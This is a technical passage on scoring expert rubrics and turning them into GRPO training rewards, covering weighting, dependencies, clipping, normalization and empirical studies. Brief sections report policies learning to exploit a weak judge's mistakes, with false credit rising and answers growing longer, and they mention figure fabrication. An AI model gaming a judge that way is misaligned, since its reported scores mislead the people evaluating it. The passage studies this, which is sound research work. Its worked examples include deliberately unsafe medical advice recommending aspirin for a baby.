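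Within a category, a criterion's weight depends on its importance level. The levels have base weights of 12 (ultra important), 5 (highly important), 2 (important) and 1 (not absolutely crucial). If $W_c$ is the category's budget and $b_i$ the base weight of criterion $i$, its effective weight is

$$
e_i = W_c \cdot \frac{b_i d_i}{\sum_{j} b_j d_j} ,
$$

where the sum runs over the criteria in that category that apply to the task. The factor $d_i$ is 0.35 for nine criteria that an agent can largely meet by keeping what was already in the workbook it received, and 1 for the rest.

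The category on assumptions, for example, has a budget of 7%. One of its criteria, worth 2.94% of the score, requires a single date cell that drives the model's whole timeline. Another requires the assumptions to be in one place. The experts considered it just as important, but the starting workbook already has a labeled sheet for assumptions, so the discount reduces it to 1.03%. In a small task where one of the category's minor criteria doesn't apply, the date criterion rises to 3.21% and the category stays at 7%.

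The budgets matter most where the number of criteria and their importance diverge.

| Category | Criteria | Budget | Share if all criteria counted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 3 | 19.0% | 2.3% |
| Structure | 27 | 14.0% | 20.9% |
| Error checks | 14 | 13.0% | 10.9% |
| Formatting | 36 | 9.5% | 27.9% |

Formatting conventions are easy to list, so there are 36 of them. Without budgets they would count twelve times as much as accuracy, rather than half as much. When all the criteria apply, effective weights range from 0.08% for saving the file in the right format to 10.36% for getting the final calculations right.

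PaperBench has a different tree for each paper, whereas MBABench-2.0 uses the same budgets for every task. Shared budgets make scores easier to compare between tasks, and they let Poeltl and colleagues test their judge on each criterion separately. They work because financial models have a lot in common. They would suit medical questions less well, since the right balance between accuracy and completeness depends on the question.

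Even the largest effective weight is small for a must-have item, so a workbook with wrong final answers can keep almost 90% of its score. Poeltl and colleagues warn that an agent would generally score around 50% for returning the starting workbook unchanged. They therefore rank agents by a separate pass rule, which requires correct final calculations and allows only a few other violations. Claude Fable 5.1, running in Claude Code at its highest effort setting, averaged a score of 90.1, but the best of more than 20 agents passed 16% of the tasks.

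### Requirements that depend on one another

Nesting shows which requirements are parts of a larger one, but not which requirements depend on others. For example, training a model and evaluating it might be siblings in a PaperBench tree, even though the evaluation is worthless if the training went wrong. Starace and colleagues put later steps after earlier ones, so the order of the children gives some indication of dependencies, but it doesn't show which earlier steps a leaf needs. The order also doesn't affect the weighted average. The researchers suggest adding dependency graphs in future work.

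*Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark of 130 web research tasks, builds some dependencies into the tree. Its trees have 50 nodes on average and up to 603. Their writers can mark a node as *critical*, meaning that its parent gets zero if the node doesn't have a perfect score. Critical nodes earn nothing themselves. If they all pass, the parent's score is the plain average of its non-critical children:

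$$
s(v) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if any critical child scores below 1,} \\ \text{average of the non-critical children} & \text{if all critical children score 1,} \\ 1 & \text{if all critical children score 1 and there are no others.} \end{cases}
$$

In one task, the user wants five pieces of furniture within a budget. The budget is critical and each piece is non-critical, so an answer with three suitable pieces scores 0.6 if it keeps to the budget and 0 if it doesn't. Every requirement for the wardrobe is critical, so a wardrobe that meets all but one scores 0. Writers can also mark a node as *sequential*, which means that if one child fails, the children after it get no credit. If the task is to find a paper and then its first author's email address, an agent that finds the wrong paper gets no credit for the address.

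A physician might not expect that the formula can give zero to a response that meets every critical criterion. Suppose urgent care and avoiding aspirin are critical in the fever rubric, and B, C and D are non-critical children. R2 and R3 get zero, as intended. But R1 also gets zero, because it meets none of the three criteria that earn credit, even though it meets both critical ones. To reward R1, the physician would have to add a non-critical node for urgent care beside the critical one.

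When a critical node has children of its own, even a score of 0.9 counts as a failure, so any partial credit inside it is lost. This is tolerable in *Mind2Web 2* because its judges are very accurate, but most expert rubrics have no judge that good. In a check of 720 leaf verdicts, the *Mind2Web 2* judge made only seven real mistakes, while the human checker made 27.

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, propose a softer rule for judges that make more mistakes. They call it false credit propagation when a criterion adds points, or deducts them, although the condition that makes it relevant is missing. Their method draws arrows between the criteria of a flat rubric, from each prerequisite to the criteria that depend on it. Let $p_i$ be the judge's score for criterion $i$, between 0 and 1. The adjusted score is

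$$
q_i = p_i \prod_{j} \bigl( q_j + (1 - q_j)\,\lambda_{ji} \bigr) ,
$$

where $j$ runs over the prerequisites of $i$, and $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of credit that survives if prerequisite $j$ is missing. This share is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite and 0.2 for a strong one. It is 0 when the prerequisite determines whether the criterion applies at all. A penalty for leaving out a note about medical uncertainty, for example, should apply only if the answer gives medical advice. The reward is then the usual weighted sum, divided by the positive points, with $q_i$ in place of $p_i$.

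A prerequisite can make advice on fluids count for little in an answer that doesn't send the baby to urgent care, which a plain weighted sum can't do. If A is a strong prerequisite for B, C and D, R2 keeps a fifth of its 10 points. If the judge is only half sure that an answer mentions urgent care, the answer keeps 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 of those points, so an uncertain verdict lowers the score less than it would with a strict gate.

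The designs treat the fever answers very differently.

| Answer | Flat sum, divided by positive points | Tree with two branches | Critical nodes | Strong prerequisite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1: urgent care only | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.50 |
| R2: everything except urgent care | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.10 |
| R3: everything, plus aspirin | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Everything, without aspirin | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

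Only the critical nodes address the aspirin. The tree doesn't allow penalties, and the prerequisite doesn't help because R3 does send the parent to urgent care.

Lv and colleagues trained two small models with GRPO, varying only how the reward combined the verdicts. The table gives average scores on tests of medical conversation, writing and legal reasoning.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
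|---|---|---|
| Flat weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Same arrows, strict gates | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Same arrows, partial credit | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Strict gates did worse than ignoring the dependencies, probably because one wrong verdict on a prerequisite removes the credit for everything that depends on it. The arrows also have to be correct. On 500 HealthBench conversations, the flat sum led to a score of 56.7, the real arrows to 62.9 and randomly rearranged arrows to 55.8. The real arrows also beat the flat sum under HealthBench's official grading setup, by 61.5 to 55.2 averaged over the two models, which is a little surprising because a flat reward resembles the official score more closely.

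An expert can get much of the benefit without a new formula by writing the conditions into the criteria. When Lv and colleagues did this and kept the flat sum, the average over both models rose from 66.5 to 70.2. The arrows raised it to 73.3, so rewriting the criteria gave a little more than half of that improvement. A physician could do the same by changing criterion C to "sends the parent to urgent care and advises on fluids".

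The method has weaknesses. A language model drew the arrows, and although human checkers accepted 91.7% of a sample, nobody measured how many arrows the model missed. The method also withholds deserved credit. Where human labels showed that the prerequisite was met, dependent criteria kept about 65% of their value on average, compared with 23% under strict gates. Because the rule also applies to penalties, a misplaced arrow can wrongly reduce one. If someone made urgent care a strong prerequisite for the aspirin penalty, an answer that neglected urgent care and recommended aspirin would lose 1.6 points for the aspirin instead of 8.

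### Training on structured rubrics

Using a PaperBench tree as a training reward would be expensive. At the 2025 price of about $66 per grading, grading 16 attempts at one paper would cost over $1,000, and each attempt also takes hours. The most similar training so far uses much simpler rubrics.

*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (August 2026) describes Faraday, a model that learned to replicate single figures instead of whole papers. Its tasks come from Replica, a collection of 310 tasks based on 100 papers. In each task, the agent receives a paper with one results figure removed and has an hour on part of a GPU to reproduce the figure by running real experiments. Faraday is a version of Qwen3.6-27B that plans the work and delegates the programming to a much larger coding agent.

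Its rubrics are flat lists rather than trees, and they have no pass/fail leaves or expert weights. Claude Opus 4.7 writes a new rubric for each task, always with the same five dimensions: how closely the figure matches the original, how well the replication supports the paper's claim, whether the experiment tests what the paper describes, how well the agent used its computing budget, and whether it acted with scientific integrity. The judge scores each dimension between 0 and 1, and the reward is the average. Each dimension therefore has a weight of one fifth, and visual resemblance counts as much as integrity. A fabricated figure would lose points on several dimensions, but no rule in the averaging caps or zeroes the reward for fabrication.

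The training used GRPO with eight attempts per task, each graded three times to reduce noise. Faraday then outscored both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the training tasks and on 60% of 68 tasks from scientific fields it had not trained on. Both the reward and these scores came from the same kind of rubric and judge, so some of the gain could come from learning what the judge scores highly. Human experts preferred Faraday's work to that of both other models in 29 of 41 cases, but the researchers had picked cases in which the judge scored Faraday much higher.

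It is unclear how well the judge's rankings reflect human taste. Their correlation with human experts' rankings was 0.19, compared with 0.30 between two experts and 0.66 between two runs of the judge. The researchers chose tasks on which their judge disagreed most with a simpler one, so agreement on ordinary tasks may well be higher.

In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) trained on something closer to a weighted tree. Their rubrics for the safety of AI agents have four branches: choosing safe tools, passing safe inputs to them, giving a safe final response, and being helpful. Each branch contains weighted yes-or-no criteria, and a program can check nearly all of them. As in PaperBench, the reward is a weighted average of weighted averages, but the tree has only two levels and each branch score is rescaled to run from −1 to 1. If the agent breaks a non-negotiable criterion, the whole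 branch gets a penalty score.

After GRPO training, Qwen3-8B's average risk score on four safety tests fell from 52.7% to 15.9%. A simpler reward, which mainly checked whether the model refused and which tools it called, lowered it only to 24.2%. But accuracy on ordinary tool use also fell, from 83.7% to 79.5%.

Loye and colleagues found that branch weights made little difference. They compared one fixed set with weights that a language model chose for each task, and across three models the safety scores differed by at most 3 points and tool-use accuracy by at most 1. Removing a branch had a larger effect. Safety fell by 12 points when the branch for the final response was removed. Removing the branch for tool inputs raised safety by 6.2 points but lowered tool-use accuracy by 3.8. This fits earlier evidence from flat rubrics that the choice of criteria matters more than their exact weights.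 The comparison did not include the same criteria in a flat list, so it does not isolate the effect of grouping them.

Training can also use a structured rubric without turning it into a partial score. In *Interlock*, Hao, He and colleagues (2026) generate office tasks from graphs that link evidence to decisions, and decisions to everything that has to change as a result. For instance, a model that books a flight must also update the schedule and the budget. They keep only the attempts that pass every required criterion and fine-tune the model to imitate them. On 600 workplace automation tasks from another benchmark, this raised the pass rate of Qwen3.6-27B from 14.3% to 18.3%. An attempt that books the flight but doesn't update the budget is discarded, however many minor criteria it meets. However, the model learns nothing from a task it never completes, which is the problem that PaperBench's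 partial credit was meant to solve.

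## How points and normalization enter the training update

GRPO updates the policy based only on how each answer compares with the other answers to the same prompt. Some choices about points and normalization therefore have no effect on training, while others barely matter in a test but change what the policy learns.

### The group-relative advantage

Suppose the policy writes $G$ answers to one prompt and they receive the rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$. GRPO turns each reward into a *group-relative advantage*,

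$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $\sigma$ their standard deviation. Training then raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer with a positive advantage, and lowers it in an answer with a negative one. The larger the advantage, the stronger the push.

Now replace every reward in the group with $aR_i + b$, where $a$ is positive. The mean becomes $a\mu + b$ and the standard deviation becomes $a\sigma$, so the new advantage is

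$$\frac{(aR_i + b) - (a\mu + b)}{a\sigma} = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma} = A_i .$$

Adding a constant to a prompt's rewards or multiplying them by a positive constant therefore does not change the update. Positive-sum normalization multiplies the raw total by $1/P$. Min-max normalization multiplies it by $1/(P+N)$ and adds $N/(P+N)$. The two methods can rank models differently in a test, but without clipping they train a policy in the same way. The same holds for deducting points for a fault and awarding them for its absence. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) rely on this invariance when they leave random criteria out of the reward at each step. The whole group shares the same shortened rubric, so the choice of denominator cancels.

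A physician can't make a prompt more important by doubling all its points, because only the ratios between the points matter. In the *PanCanBench* example, one oncology fellow gave more points overall than the other, but only the difference in their proportions would affect training.

The constants must be the same for every answer in the group. A length correction doesn't meet this condition because it changes long and short answers by different amounts. The scale also matters if developers add a second reward before computing the advantage. Fan and Yoon, for instance, add a reward for how many factual questions a small model can answer from the response alone. If someone combined such a reward with the fever rubric, switching from positive-sum to min-max scores would shrink every rubric difference from $1/20$ to $1/32$ per point, so the second reward would count 1.6 times as much relative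 to the rubric.

### What clipping does to the advantages

Clipping changes only the negative scores rather than rescaling the whole group, so normalization doesn't cancel its effect. Clipping each positive-sum score at zero gives the following results for the five fever answers.

| Answer | Score | Advantage | Clipped score | Advantage after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1: urgent care only | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
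| R2: everything except urgent care | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| R3: everything, plus aspirin | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 1.06 |
| R4: fluids, aspirin and a blind dose | −0.45 | −1.70 | 0 | −1.21 |
| R5: empty | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.21 |

Without clipping, training pushes against R4 about three times as hard as against the empty answer. With clipping, it pushes against both equally, so the policy no longer learns that R4's dangerous answer is worse than an empty one. Clipping also slightly reinforces R3, which also recommends aspirin, more than before. R3's lead over the average falls from 0.37 to 0.28, but the standard deviation it is divided by falls by a larger proportion, from 0.40 to 0.26.

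Clipping is most harmful when every answer in the group scores below zero. Suppose a weak policy writes three answers to the fever question that meet none of the wanted criteria. One recommends aspirin and gives a blind dose, for a total of −12. Another recommends aspirin (−8), and the third gives a blind dose (−4). Without clipping, their advantages are −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and the policy learns to move away from the worst answer. Clipping sets all three scores to zero, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

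Clipping can help, though. The rubric from the discussion of normalization has one positive criterion worth 5 points and two penalties of 10 each. If two answers score 1, two score 0 and one commits both faults and scores −4, the average is −0.4. The two answers that scored 0 did nothing right, but they have a positive advantage of 0.22, so training encourages them only because a much worse answer was in the group. Clipping raises the −4 to 0, which changes their advantage to −0.82.

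Papers differ on whether to clip the rubric reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the clipped positive-sum score as the standard rubric reward, and Fan and Yoon clip the rubric part of their reward. Wang and colleagues don't clip, and neither do Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) in *CoCA*, a method for tracing credit back to individual criteria. HealthBench probably clips only a model's average score, so clipping every training reward would differ from the benchmark's scoring.

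Other caps on penalties create the same problem. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) starts from full marks and subtracts for each fault, up to a limit. Past that limit, further faults don't change the reward, so an answer with ten serious faults may get the same reward as one with five.

### Leaving out the standard deviation

Some developers use a version of GRPO that subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* as Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO done right". They objected that this division gives extra weight to prompts on which the answers score almost alike, usually because the prompt is very easy or very hard. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the example of a group that splits seven to one, where the small standard deviation inflates the advantages.

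With a rubric, the single difference in such a group may be trivial. Suppose seven of eight answers to the fever question get full marks, and the eighth misses only the two points for explaining how to take a temperature. Its advantage is −2.65, the same as if it had missed only the ten points for urgent care, or if it were perfect and the judge had overlooked a sentence.

Dr. GRPO avoids this but removes part of the invariance. A constant added to every score still cancels when the algorithm subtracts the mean, but a multiplier no longer does. The score's denominator therefore determines how strongly each prompt affects the policy update.

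| Answer | Positive-sum, minus the mean | Min-max, minus the mean |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| R2 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| R3 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| R4 | −0.68 | −0.43 |
| R5 | −0.23 | −0.14 |

With min-max scores, adding a penalty to a prompt's rubric shrinks the advantage of every answer to that prompt, even if no answer triggers the penalty. If the physician added an 8-point penalty for advising the parent to wait until morning, R1's advantage would fall from 0.17 to 0.14 and the others would shrink in proportion. Prompts with serious possible harms would therefore tend to have the least effect on the training update.

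Positive-sum scores have the opposite tendency. The best and worst possible answers to the fever question are 1.6 apart, but on the rubric with 5 positive points and 20 points of penalties they are 5 apart, so that prompt can affect the update about three times as much. If developers used raw points instead, prompts with long rubrics would dominate. The choice of denominator therefore matters when developers drop the standard deviation, although it makes no difference under ordinary GRPO.

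There is also an argument for keeping the division. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out the size of the update when each answer is simply right or wrong. If $k$ of $G$ answers are right, the standard deviation is

$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G} .$$

The GRPO update is proportional to $\sigma$, the standard deviation of rewards within the group, and the Dr. GRPO update is proportional to $\sigma^2$. With eight answers, a group with a single success gets 66% of the update of an evenly split group under GRPO, but only 44% under Dr. GRPO. GRPO's division by $\sigma$ therefore helps the policy learn from hard prompts. In a simulated training run, GRPO kept improving on the hardest prompts, while Dr. GRPO stalled on them.

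Experiments with several rewards disagree on whether GRPO works better with or without the standard deviation. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) trained translation models for both accuracy and readability. In four of five comparisons, a model judge preferred the Dr. GRPO translations to the originals more often than it preferred the GRPO translations to the originals. In *GDPO*, however, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to call software tools in a fixed format. After GRPO, 76% of its outputs had the right format, but none did when they removed the standard deviation. Neither experiment used expert rubrics, so they don't show which version works better with a physician's points.

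### Why a large weight may teach nothing

The advantage of an answer can be split exactly into one piece for each criterion. Let $g_{ij}$ be 1 if answer $i$ meets criterion $j$, and let $\bar g_j$ be the share of answers in the group that meet it. Zhu and colleagues show that, with positive-sum scores and no clipping,

$$R_i - \mu = \frac{1}{P}\sum_j w_j\,(g_{ij} - \bar g_j) .$$

Each criterion contributes its weight times the difference between the answer's verdict and the group's average verdict. If all the answers get the same verdict, that difference is zero and the criterion has no effect, however many points it carries. Ordinary GRPO then divides the whole sum by $\sigma$, which leaves a contribution of zero unchanged.

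The table shows the points each criterion contributes to eight answers in a group, before any division. The last column is the standard deviation of these points, which measures how much the criterion can influence the comparison.

| Weight | Answers that meet it | Contribution if met | Contribution if not met | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | 0 of 8 | none | 0 | 0 |
| +10 | 1 of 8 | +8.75 | −1.25 | 3.3 |
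| +10 | 8 of 8 | 0 | none | 0 |
| +2 | 4 of 8 | +1 | −1 | 1.0 |
| −8 | 0 of 8 | none | 0 | 0 |
| −8 | 1 of 8 | −7 | +1 | 2.6 |

If no sampled answer meets a must-have item worth 10 points, that item changes the policy less than an optional item worth 2 points that half of the answers meet. The physician could raise the 10 points to 1,000 without changing the update. In a test, the missing 10 points would still lower the score every time.

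This also happens with criteria that the policy has already mastered. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a math model on two rewards, one for correct answers and one for staying within a length limit. The model learned to stay within the limit in about 100 steps. They then tried lowering the weight on length so that the model would concentrate on correctness. The share of overlong answers to competition problems hardly changed at three-quarters or half the original weight, and clearly rose only at a quarter. One possible reason, based on the formula, is that the length reward rarely varies once nearly every answer respects the limit, so changing its weight has little effect.

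When no answer in the group meets a rubric item, reweighting the scores can't supply the missing behavior, as Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation*. The policy first has to produce an answer that meets the item. When their policy rarely shows an ability, they generate half of the eight answers with extra guidance toward it, then train the policy on those answers as responses to the original question, without the guidance.

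Fan and Yoon instead adjust the weights during training. They pool criteria with similar roles across prompts and raise the weights of the types that the policy misses more often than average, but never let a nice-to-have item outweigh a comparable must-have. This can help on prompts where some answers succeed, but not where all of them fail, because the larger weight is then multiplied by zero.

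#### Rarely triggered penalties

This affects penalties more than most criteria, because experts usually write them for serious faults that are rare in a decent policy's answers. If the policy recommends aspirin in 1% of its answers, 92% of groups of eight and 85% of groups of 16 will contain no such answer, and the penalty has no effect in those groups. Even with groups of 64, more than half would contain no such answer.

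The penalty does act when the fault appears, so what matters is the average over many groups. Bay and Yearick's result for Dr. GRPO carries over to a single criterion, because the reward is a sum. If the policy triggers a criterion with probability $p$, and the criterion is unrelated to the others, the average push on its odds is proportional to

$$|w|\,p\,(1-p) .$$

For an optional item worth 2 points that half the answers meet, this is 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. For the aspirin penalty of −8, which applies to 1% of answers, it is 8 × 0.0099, or about 0.08. The physician would have to deduct about 50 points for the aspirin penalty to match the optional item's 0.5.

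The training pressure against a fault weakens as the fault becomes rarer. This is partly appropriate, since a policy that seldom commits a fault has less to unlearn. But a rate of 1% may still be far too high for a dangerous recommendation, so training on a modest number of sampled answers is a poor way to drive a rare fault close to zero.

A whole group of answers contributes nothing to the training update only when all of them get the same total. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) points out that this holds however high the total is. Such ties are common with right-or-wrong rewards. Bay and Yearick estimate from published solve rates for about 216,000 math problems that 44% of groups of eight answers would be tied. With ten or more criteria, the answers are more likely to differ on at least one. If the most important criterion contributes nothing, that is then easy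 to miss, because the reward still varies and training appears to work.

#### What the split shows for the fever answers

Applying the formula to R3 explains its high advantage. Urgent care contributes +6 points, the temperature threshold +3, fluids and taking a temperature +1.2 each, and avoiding a blind dose +0.8, while the aspirin contributes −4.8. The sum is +7.4, so the update raises the probability of everything in R3, including the sentence that recommends aspirin.

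Zhu and colleagues try to direct each criterion's credit to the right part of the answer. They measure how much the policy's next-token predictions change when a criterion's text is added to the prompt, then give a larger share of that criterion's contribution to the tokens whose predictions change most. In R3, most of the −4.8 would ideally fall on the aspirin sentence. In tests on medicine and science questions, the method improved on ordinary rubric training by 4.2% on average.

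In the fever group, the three answers that advise on fluids (R2, R3 and R4) have an average total of 4.33, while the two that don't (R1 and R5) average 5. Training on this group therefore slightly discourages advice on fluids, although the physician gave it 3 points, because R4 combines that advice with two serious faults. Such coincidences should largely average out over many groups, but if a policy regularly puts a useful feature and a fault in the same answers, the fault will keep counting against the useful feature.

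A single wrong verdict can also reverse the update. Suppose R1 only remarked that doctors sometimes see babies with fevers, and the judge wrongly counted this as telling the parent to go to urgent care. R1 would still have its 10 points and an advantage of +5.4 before division. With the correct verdict it would have 0 points, the average would fall to 2.6, and training would make R1 less likely rather than more likely. Fan and Yoon found such reversals when they removed undeserved credit from groups recorded during training.

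### Normalizing each criterion separately

If influence depends on how much the verdicts vary, one remedy is to even out the variation before adding anything up. Each criterion then gets its own standardized score within the group, and the weights come in afterwards:

$$A_i = \sum_j w_j\,\frac{g_{ij} - \bar g_j}{\sigma_j}, \qquad \sigma_j = \sqrt{\bar g_j(1-\bar g_j)} .$$

If all the answers get the same score on a criterion, $\sigma_j = 0$ and the algorithm leaves that criterion out. For every other criterion, the standard deviation of its contribution now equals the absolute value of its weight, so a criterion worth 10 points has five times the influence of one worth 2, whether one answer meets it or four do.

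Ichihara and colleagues proposed normalizing each reward separately when training with several at once. They proved that when the rewards are uncorrelated, each reward's correlation with the GRPO advantage is its standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total reward, so the reward that varies most dominates. In their English-to-Japanese experiment, readability varied more than accuracy, and one model trained with GRPO ended up writing simple English. A model judge preferred its output to the original model's in 35.6% of cases, compared with 68.8% when the rewards were normalized separately.

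Liu, Dong and colleagues also normalize each reward separately, then normalize again across all the prompts in a batch. In their example with two answers and two yes-or-no rewards, GRPO gives an answer the same advantage whether it wins on one reward or both. With separate normalization, winning on both doubles the advantage. In their tool-calling experiment, average accuracy was 30.2% with GRPO and 32.8% with separate normalization for the smaller model, and 39.2% and 40.9% for the larger one.

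Two or three separate rewards are far fewer than the criteria in a 15-item rubric. Huang and colleagues come closer to that case by standardizing each criterion across the eight answers to a question. They set a criterion to zero if its scores barely vary or if fewer than six of the eight verdicts are valid. They then group the criteria into two to five abilities, such as explaining mechanisms or assessing evidence, average within each ability, and weight the abilities equally. Their full method also gives extra credit for the policy's weakest ability and uses the guided answers described earlier.

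Qwen3-4B was trained on 2,460 science questions using several training methods, which were compared on four tests. One method standardizes the scores for each criterion and then averages them. Another, RuscaRL, adds up the criterion scores and then standardizes the total, as in ordinary GRPO, but it also shows the model parts of the rubric early in training.

| Test | Before training | Sum, then standardize (RuscaRL) | Standardize each criterion | Full method |
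|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA | 64.5 | 69.3 | 69.4 | 71.9 |
| SQAv2 | 81.4 | 81.2 | 84.0 | 85.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 42.8 | 41.9 | 45.2 | 47.6 |
| RubricHub science | 50.8 | 53.1 | 54.9 | 55.0 |

Standardizing each criterion scored two to three points higher than summing first on three of the four tests, and at least as high on the fourth. This is encouraging, but RuscaRL's hints could also account for the difference. The effects of the full method's parts are just as hard to separate. On 128 development questions, the full method scored 55.4, removing only the guided answers or only the extra credit lowered the score to about 48, and the simple version, which has neither, scored 54.3.

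#### When separate normalization amplifies mistakes

Separate normalization strengthens rare penalties. In groups of 16, a fault that the policy commits 1% of the time would need a deduction of about 26 points, instead of about 50, to influence the update as much as the optional 2-point item. The penalty still has no effect in the 85% of groups where the fault never appears.

Separate normalization amplifies the judge's mistakes in the same way. If the judge wrongly finds aspirin in one of 16 answers that contain none, the 8-point penalty contributes −7.5 to that answer in the ordinary sum and −31 after separate normalization. When almost every answer passes a criterion, a large share of the recorded failures may be mistakes by the judge.

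In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with judges that return a graded score for each criterion. Such a judge may separate good and bad answers by a wide margin on one criterion and a narrow one on another, so equal weights don't give the criteria equal influence. Using correct labels to rescale every criterion to the same margin made the rankings worse, contrary to what they expected. The share of groups in exactly the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another, partly because dividing by a narrow margin enlarges the noise in that criterion. They got better results by limiting how far any one criterion could separate two answers.

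POW3R gives more weight to the criteria on which the group's verdicts vary most. When Yang, Guo and colleagues tried it in place of random dropout, it did worse than ordinary training.

If every answer in a group fails an essential criterion, with graded scores between 0.1 and 0.3, rescaling the scores to fill the range from 0 to 1 would give the highest-scoring answer full credit even though it failed. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) prevents this with a threshold. If all the scores in a group are below the threshold, the method rescales them to the range from 0 to 0.5, and if all are above it, to the range from 0.5 to 1. This step does not change yes-or-no verdicts.

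Methods also differ in how they use the expert's points. Liu, Dong and colleagues apply the weights after normalizing, as in the formula above, but the simple version that Huang and colleagues tested gives every active criterion the same weight. For the fever answers, this difference in weighting matters far more than the normalization does.

| Answer | Ordinary GRPO | Each criterion standardized, physician's points | Each criterion standardized, equal weights |
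|---|---|---|---|
| R1: urgent care only | 0.68 | 0.67 | −0.09 |
| R2: everything except urgent care | 0.68 | 0.67 | 1.11 |
| R3: everything, plus aspirin | 0.93 | 0.91 | 1.11 |
| R4: fluids, aspirin and a blind dose | −1.70 | −1.73 | −1.43 |
| R5: empty | −0.58 | −0.53 | −0.69 |

With the physician's points, the advantages hardly change and R3 still ranks first. With equal weights, R1, the answer that only recommends urgent care for the baby, drops below the group's average, so training starts to discourage it.

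## What policies learn from a weighted sum

The fever example shows which of five answers a single update favors. Finding out what a policy writes after thousands of updates requires experiments, and several research groups have now run them by training models on rubric rewards.

### A weighted sum against one overall rating

In July 2025, Gunjal and colleagues published what seems to be the first systematic comparison of a weighted sum with a single rating from a judge that has read the rubric. They trained the base Qwen2.5-7B model on about 20,000 medical prompts and, separately, on about 20,000 science prompts. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in every run, and only the reward changed.

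| Reward | What the judge does |
|---|---|
| Direct rating | Rates the answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric |
| Rating with a reference | Rates the answer from 1 to 10 against a reference answer |
| Generic rubric | Checks the same short list for every prompt, with equal weights |
| Weighted sum | Checks each criterion in the prompt's own rubric, and a formula adds the weights |
| Overall rating with rubric | Reads the prompt's own rubric with its importance labels and rates the answer from 1 to 10 |

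Policies trained on the overall rating with the rubric did best. They beat those trained on direct ratings by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Policies trained on the weighted sum also beat the original model and its instruction-tuned version. The generic rubric did worse than both of these methods because its criteria missed what each prompt required.

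Of the two best methods, only the overall rating lets a judge treat R2 as a failure for not advising urgent care for the baby, however many lesser criteria it meets. It also lets the judge mark an answer down for a mistake that the rubric doesn't list, which a weighted sum can't do. The comparison doesn't show which of these differences helped, or whether better weights would have made the weighted sum perform as well.

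The earlier finding that policies did no worse without importance labels or pitfalls is weaker evidence about weights than it seems. Another run in the paper, apparently with the same setup as the complete-rubric run, scored 1.3 points lower. If two nearly identical runs can differ that much, the 1.6 points gained without labels are weak evidence that labels do harm. These runs also probably used the overall rating, in which case removing the labels only deleted some words from the judge's prompt and did not change any weighted sum.

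The content of the rubrics made a clearer difference. Rubrics that a language model wrote without seeing a reference answer led to a score of 32.0%, compared with 35.9% for rubrics written with one. Fine-tuning directly on expert answers, without a reward, gave 20.4%.

### How much the judge's errors matter

In the main comparison, GPT-4o-mini also graded the final answers, so a policy could have scored well partly by learning what that judge wrongly accepts. To measure this effect, Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts with machine-written rubrics, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. Both runs used the same prompts, rubrics, weights and training settings. Every 25 steps, three stronger models graded the policy's answers on the same criteria.

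| Medical runs | GPT-4o-mini as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| New credit that all three stronger models rejected | rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21% throughout |
| HealthBench score (0.214 before training), best | 0.293 | 0.319 |
| HealthBench score, last | 0.277 | 0.316 |
| Growth in answer length | 4.1 times | 2.8 times |
| Change in overall quality, rated from 1 to 7 without a rubric | −2.26 | −0.95 |

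The first row covers criteria that the training judge had rejected at one check and accepted at the next. By the end of the GPT-4o-mini run, about two-thirds of this new credit, by weight, was for content that all three stronger models found missing from the answers. The training reward kept rising anyway. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

Still, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge ended well above its starting point on HealthBench, which a different model, GPT-4.1, graded. The gains Gunjal and colleagues found are therefore unlikely to come only from GPT-4o-mini's mistakes.

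A better judge removed more than half of the drop in overall quality in medicine. In two matching science runs, it cut the drop from 1.65 to 0.31, or by about four-fifths. These are single runs, but the differences are large, and they did not come from changing the weights.

The most common type of wrong credit, at 32.9% of cases, goes to an answer that supplies only one of the two things a criterion requires. Another 21.1% of cases involve answers that are merely on the right topic. Rubric writers can prevent many errors of the first type by splitting the criterion in two, but the new criteria then need smaller weights to keep the subject's share of the score unchanged.

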